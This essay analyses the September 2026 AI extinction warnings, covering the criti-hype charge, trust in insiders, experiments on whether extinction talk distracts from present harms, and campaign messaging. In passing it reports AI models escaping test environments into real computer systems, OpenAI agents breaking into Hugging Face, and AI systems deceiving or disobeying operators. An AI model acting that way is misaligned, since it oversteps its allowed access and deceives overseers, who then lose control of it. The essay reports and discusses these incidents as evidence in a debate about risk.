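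Seymour does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying, which makes the argument harder to answer than the cruder charge that they were advertising. That charge fits the facts badly. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Big Technology points out that the warnings could lead to pauses in building data centres and hurt the share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning, though it adds that whistleblowers can gain from book deals, podcasts and jobs with campaign groups. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so his incentives are different, but telling the public that his employer has no plan for controlling its product would be unlikely to help sell it.

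The charge of criti-hype also includes the claim that the warnings exaggerate what the technology can do. Unlike the speakers' motives or the warnings' side effects, this claim bears on whether the warnings are true. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI is little more than elaborate autocomplete. That was a more plausible reason to dismiss the danger when models could do less. Systems that win gold medals in mathematics and break into other companies' computers have dangerous abilities, whatever we call the process that produces them. But a capable system isn't necessarily lethal, so this answers only part of the sceptics' case.

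Leigh Phillips, also writing from the left, replied to this view in Jacobin a day after Seymour's article. Phillips accepts that AI companies exaggerate and lists earlier alarms that came to nothing, such as the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But a real danger can follow false alarms. Phillips argues that suspicion of hype "should not substitute for examining evidence", and that many people who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators and others outside the industry. One of them is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to banks' systems.

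Phillips is right that such people have no product to sell. But Bailey's concern is about a failure of the banking system, and it is not evidence that AI will kill everyone. Phillips makes a more modest claim, that advanced AI could be much more dangerous than the sceptics admit even if extinction is unlikely. The expert panel's forecasts fit that claim well.

### Who would gain from regulation

Critics also say that the big AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. If every developer had to spend $50 million on safety tests, a company with $10 billion of revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to close.

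This is a good reason to examine any proposed rule carefully, but it doesn't affect whether AI could cause extinction. The charge also fits some proposals much better than others. A temporary ban on more capable models, which Coxon thought might be necessary, would restrict the leading companies first. So would the Sanders and Casar bill, because it would forbid what they are racing to build. A costly licence for every developer would be more suspicious. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did when it applied its heavier requirements only to developers with revenues above $500 million.

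### How far to trust insiders

Prospect, a British magazine, complained that journalists had asked few questions about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and had assumed that people who make a technology know best. It described the BBC interviewer's reply to Hinton, "Wow… oh my God", as typical of this credulity. Bender similarly complained that the news treats industry insiders as the only experts.

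The charge against the speakers affects how much we should believe their warnings, because most people can't examine an unreleased model and an insider's word is a large part of their evidence. Axios admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate" but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen such models.

Insiders' knowledge is most useful for the first steps of the argument, such as how quickly AI is improving and how often it disobeys. The tournament gives this some support, because the experts underestimated progress by less than the superforecasters did. Insiders have no special knowledge of whether an AI could make a disease that reached every isolated community, or whether governments would act in time. A biologist or a diplomat may be a better guide on those questions.

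People who work on AI safety have also often chosen that work because they were already worried. A public event at Harvard shows how much such selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers asked the audience a slightly modified version of the researchers' question before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' mean of 16.2%. If senior employees do worry more, as Marks said, the reason could be that they know more, or that worried people stay longer and get promoted. An anonymous survey of all the staff at the leading companies, including the people who sell the models, would help to separate these explanations.

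A further charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and it needs evidence of a different kind.

### Present and future systems

Hubinger's two judgements, low risk now and more than 10% within ten years, are consistent because the risk can change from year to year. Spreading 10% evenly over the decade would give everyone about a 1% chance of dying because of AI in the next twelve months, but Hubinger's low rating for current models suggests that he thinks most of the danger would come later, from systems that don't exist yet. Coxon also wrote about the future: "These will *soon* be superhuman systems" (emphasis added).

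Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* made the distinction in its first sentence and reported the low rating twice. Other accounts left the rating out, including Lichtenberg's, Attack of the Fanboy's and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger gave the rating after his first post, so some of these writers may not have seen it.

The Next Web still changed the meaning of what Hubinger wrote. He wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, but the article reported that the company "is not on a path to finding" a plan, which states his doubt as a fact. The article was more careful about the 10%, which it described as a personal estimate, not a measurement.

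Axios said plainly that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, but only after a headline and opening sentence about AI killing all humans this decade. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) wrote that readers of the headlines could be forgiven for thinking that existing models were about to wipe out the species. The speakers are partly to blame, since "soon" and "the next few years" are easy to hear as "now".

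Some coverage was too reassuring about current AI systems. Financial Express wrote that Anthropic's experiments "do not show that today's AI systems can escape into the real world". That was true of the simulated experiments it described, but Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems.

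## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of the September 2026 warnings argued that talk of extinction draws attention, funding and legislation away from the harms AI already causes. Experiments provide little evidence that such warnings make the public care less about present harms. The evidence on laws and funding mostly points the same way but is much weaker, and the suspicion that warnings help AI companies escape blame has hardly been tested. Campaigners who fear extinction may be tempted to emphasize harms closer to people's daily lives instead, because those do more to make people act.

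### The charge

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept six days after Coxon resigned. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had just called for slower AI development. Lennard found the timing suspicious, since Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believed, existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", such as those from data centres and military AI, while they grew very rich.

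A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of rules. A House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper adds that the usual contrast between present and future harms neglects poorer countries, whichever harms are put first.

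The strongest argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is that attention and money are limited. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has a few months of hearings, and a foundation has a fixed budget. Extinction is more dramatic than a higher electricity bill, so it may get more coverage, hearing time and funding even if it is much less likely. Companies may also prefer to discuss extinction because warning that a future system might kill everyone doesn't make them liable for compensation, whereas they risk a lawsuit if they admit that their gas turbines make the neighbours ill.

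The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. The warnings might make ordinary people care less about present harms, lead legislators and funders to neglect them, or let companies escape blame for them.

### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract ordinary people from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a striking result afterwards and claim to have predicted it.

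Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

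The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
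| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so about three would have passed that test by luck even if all were false. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

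The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that the headlines reduced concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

One result supports the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A biased hiring system might well look less serious next to the end of humanity. But the larger June experiment found a slight rise instead. A rough calculation from its unadjusted p-values suggests that it rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate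 harm. The headlines could still have this effect in Britain, because the May sample was half British and the June sample was entirely American.

### What five headlines cannot show

A participant can give both kinds of harm a higher score, but an editor who runs another story about extinction has to leave something out. If a newspaper replaced four of its ten weekly AI stories about data centres with stories about extinction, its readers might still rate both dangers as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, but they would learn less about data centres.

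The experiments also measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of prominent warnings, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Hoes seems to recognise this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying, more cautiously than the paper's title, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

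*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says that questions about institutions, funding and regulation remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

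In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both. Fear of extinction can't be crowding out much else if so few people treat it as a priority. However, the poll dates from May and June 2026, before the September warnings reached a far larger audience.

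### Laws and budgets

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim about institutions by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes effort away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear does, since it would have increased both investment and worry. The three questions are good, but there is reason to check the examples, because one coauthor, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

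Defenders of extinction warnings point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. Critics of the warnings now have a better example in SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law that California passed in 2025. It leaves out pollution and unemployment, although the legislature's own staff considered those harms better established. But legislators evidently had time for both present harms and catastrophic risk, since California passed a law on automated dismissals a year later and about 30 states now restrict deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

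The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is more plausible for international meetings, such as the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting should deal with global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is reasonable for a single summit, but it would not excuse a government that neglected local problems.

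Counting laws is weak evidence because nobody knows how many would have passed without the warnings. Forty states might have acted instead of thirty, or the warnings might have helped. Swoboda and colleagues argue that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, and that rules for present systems may also reduce later dangers. They concede that reducing present harms and preventing extinction sometimes conflict. Someone worried about bias might spend money cleaning a model's training data, which might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

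There is little data on funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after extinction warnings had made front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they are weak evidence about 2026. A proper test would be to add up what the main foundations spent on each kind of harm every year and check whether one budget grew at the other's expense.

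More recent figures suggest that industry lobbying is a bigger obstacle to laws on present harms than talk of extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million to spend. In Britain, AI companies and their allies had over 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. European lawmakers have delayed and weakened key parts of the AI Act. The essay attributes such retreats to organised industry pressure, and companies would have reason to apply that pressure even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

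Local resistance to data centres also grew while the warnings continued. According to the essay, over 800 groups in 49 states now oppose projects, more than twice as many as at the start of 2026. Opposition held up $156 billion of construction in 2025 and another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, also endorsed a candidate for local office in New Mexico who was campaigning against a $165 billion data centre.

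All these figures predate September. To find out whether the latest warnings drew attention away from present harms, researchers could compare local news coverage of data centres, or attendance at planning meetings, in the weeks before and after Coxon's post. They would need to allow for the November elections, which would have changed both anyway.

### Whether companies escape blame

This claim has the least evidence on either side. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whom they blamed for AI's harms. In a simple experiment, researchers could show some participants an executive's warning about extinction and then ask all participants how much AI companies should pay for the pollution their data centres cause.

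Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies use the warnings to avoid regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and talking up a danger is risky because it makes politicians more worried. Events in September 2026 support this argument, since the warnings alarmed politicians, and even Lennard noted that AI shares had fallen. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google's response to a present harm in 2024, when its chief executive called an image generator's biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline.

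But that example shows only that companies respond to embarrassment. An inaccurate picture damages a brand in a day, while early deaths from power station smoke have no obvious culprit and can go unmentioned for years. Even if the warnings don't reduce regulation overall, they can suit a company by moving the discussion from harms it would have to pay for now to harms it may never have to pay for. Lennard's suspicion is plausible, but so far it rests on motive and timing.

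Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests that exaggeration could cause harm more directly. It argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and medicine before it was ready, and makes newcomers more likely to accept its mistakes. This is a good objection to boasts about AI, but it applies less well to warnings, because a hospital manager who hears that AI systems deceive their operators has a reason not to buy one.

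### Which harms make people act

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random. Unlike a rating scale, this forces people to choose between harms.

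Among the themes, jobs ranked first on average, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against extinction, so they had no motive to find this. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced, but they admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

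Each theme had only three messages, so its score depends heavily on their wording. Most of the poor score for mental health came from one unpopular message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. The method also measures which messages people prefer, not whether people would act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

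A British trial partly conflicts with these results. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. Extinction came last in both studies, but in Britain jobs scored far below environmental harm. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, so nobody knows whether one would have beaten jobs in America too. The studies also differed in country, method and date.

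In the British trial, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may help explain why data centres provoke so much opposition, since residents have a specific company to be angry with and a planning meeting to attend.

The essay compares two campaigns. PauseAI, a group campaigning about extinction, drew about 300 people to the largest protest it had ever held, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The essay also reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the extinction argument to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, so an argument that fails with the public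 may still work with legislators.

More recent research suggests that warnings of catastrophe can also persuade the public when they cite a real event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups took catastrophic risk much more seriously. The researchers also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole shift.

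### When choosing a harm to talk about is fair

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships, then turn the resulting pressure into broad rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for damage. They hope these rules would also reduce catastrophic risks.

Starting with the harm an audience cares about is ordinary persuasion, and a thirty-second advertisement has no room for every danger. This approach is fair when the harm is real and the proposed rule would reduce it. For example, a campaigner who mostly fears extinction can honestly tell parents that safety tests might protect their children from a dangerous chatbot.

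Campaigning on a harm becomes misleading when that harm is not why the campaigner wants the rule. Suppose someone wants to stop companies from training more powerful models but tells a town that the problem is water. The company then switches to dry cooling, which uses almost no water. The residents have what they asked for, but the campaigner still objects, and the residents may reasonably feel used. If campaigners would keep their demand even after somebody fixed the harm they named, they should give their other reason too.

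Campaigners can also mislead people about the size of a harm. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid cases, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think a harm is more common than it may be. They then recommend such stories for raising public interest, however common the harm is, which relies on the mistake they have just described. A campaigner could tell the same story fairly by adding how often such deaths happen, or by saying that nobody knows. Because messages about jobs are popular, campaigners may also be tempted to repeat the figure of 97 million lost jobs without its caveats.

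Engagious recommends a more open approach, in which the audience hears all the campaigner's reasons. The campaigner begins with jobs, data centres and children, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, and ends with catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. Engagious also describes using the credibility of present concerns to introduce catastrophic ones, but evidence that AI has reduced hiring is not evidence that it could kill everyone. The Hugging Face incident is more relevant, but it is still weak evidence for that claim.

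Campaigners may not need to hide their reasons to win support for particular rules. People in the first Engagious groups backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also found that support for oversight persisted across different versions of the question. Which harm campaigners emphasize probably matters more for getting people to a protest or a planning meeting than for winning their agreement.

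Anger about local harms may not lead to rules against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about children could end with parental controls and no wider oversight. Britain offers a more hopeful precedent, since the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about a broad online safety law. But when a town blocks a data centre, the models that would have run there don't have to pass any new safety tests, and the company can train them elsewhere.
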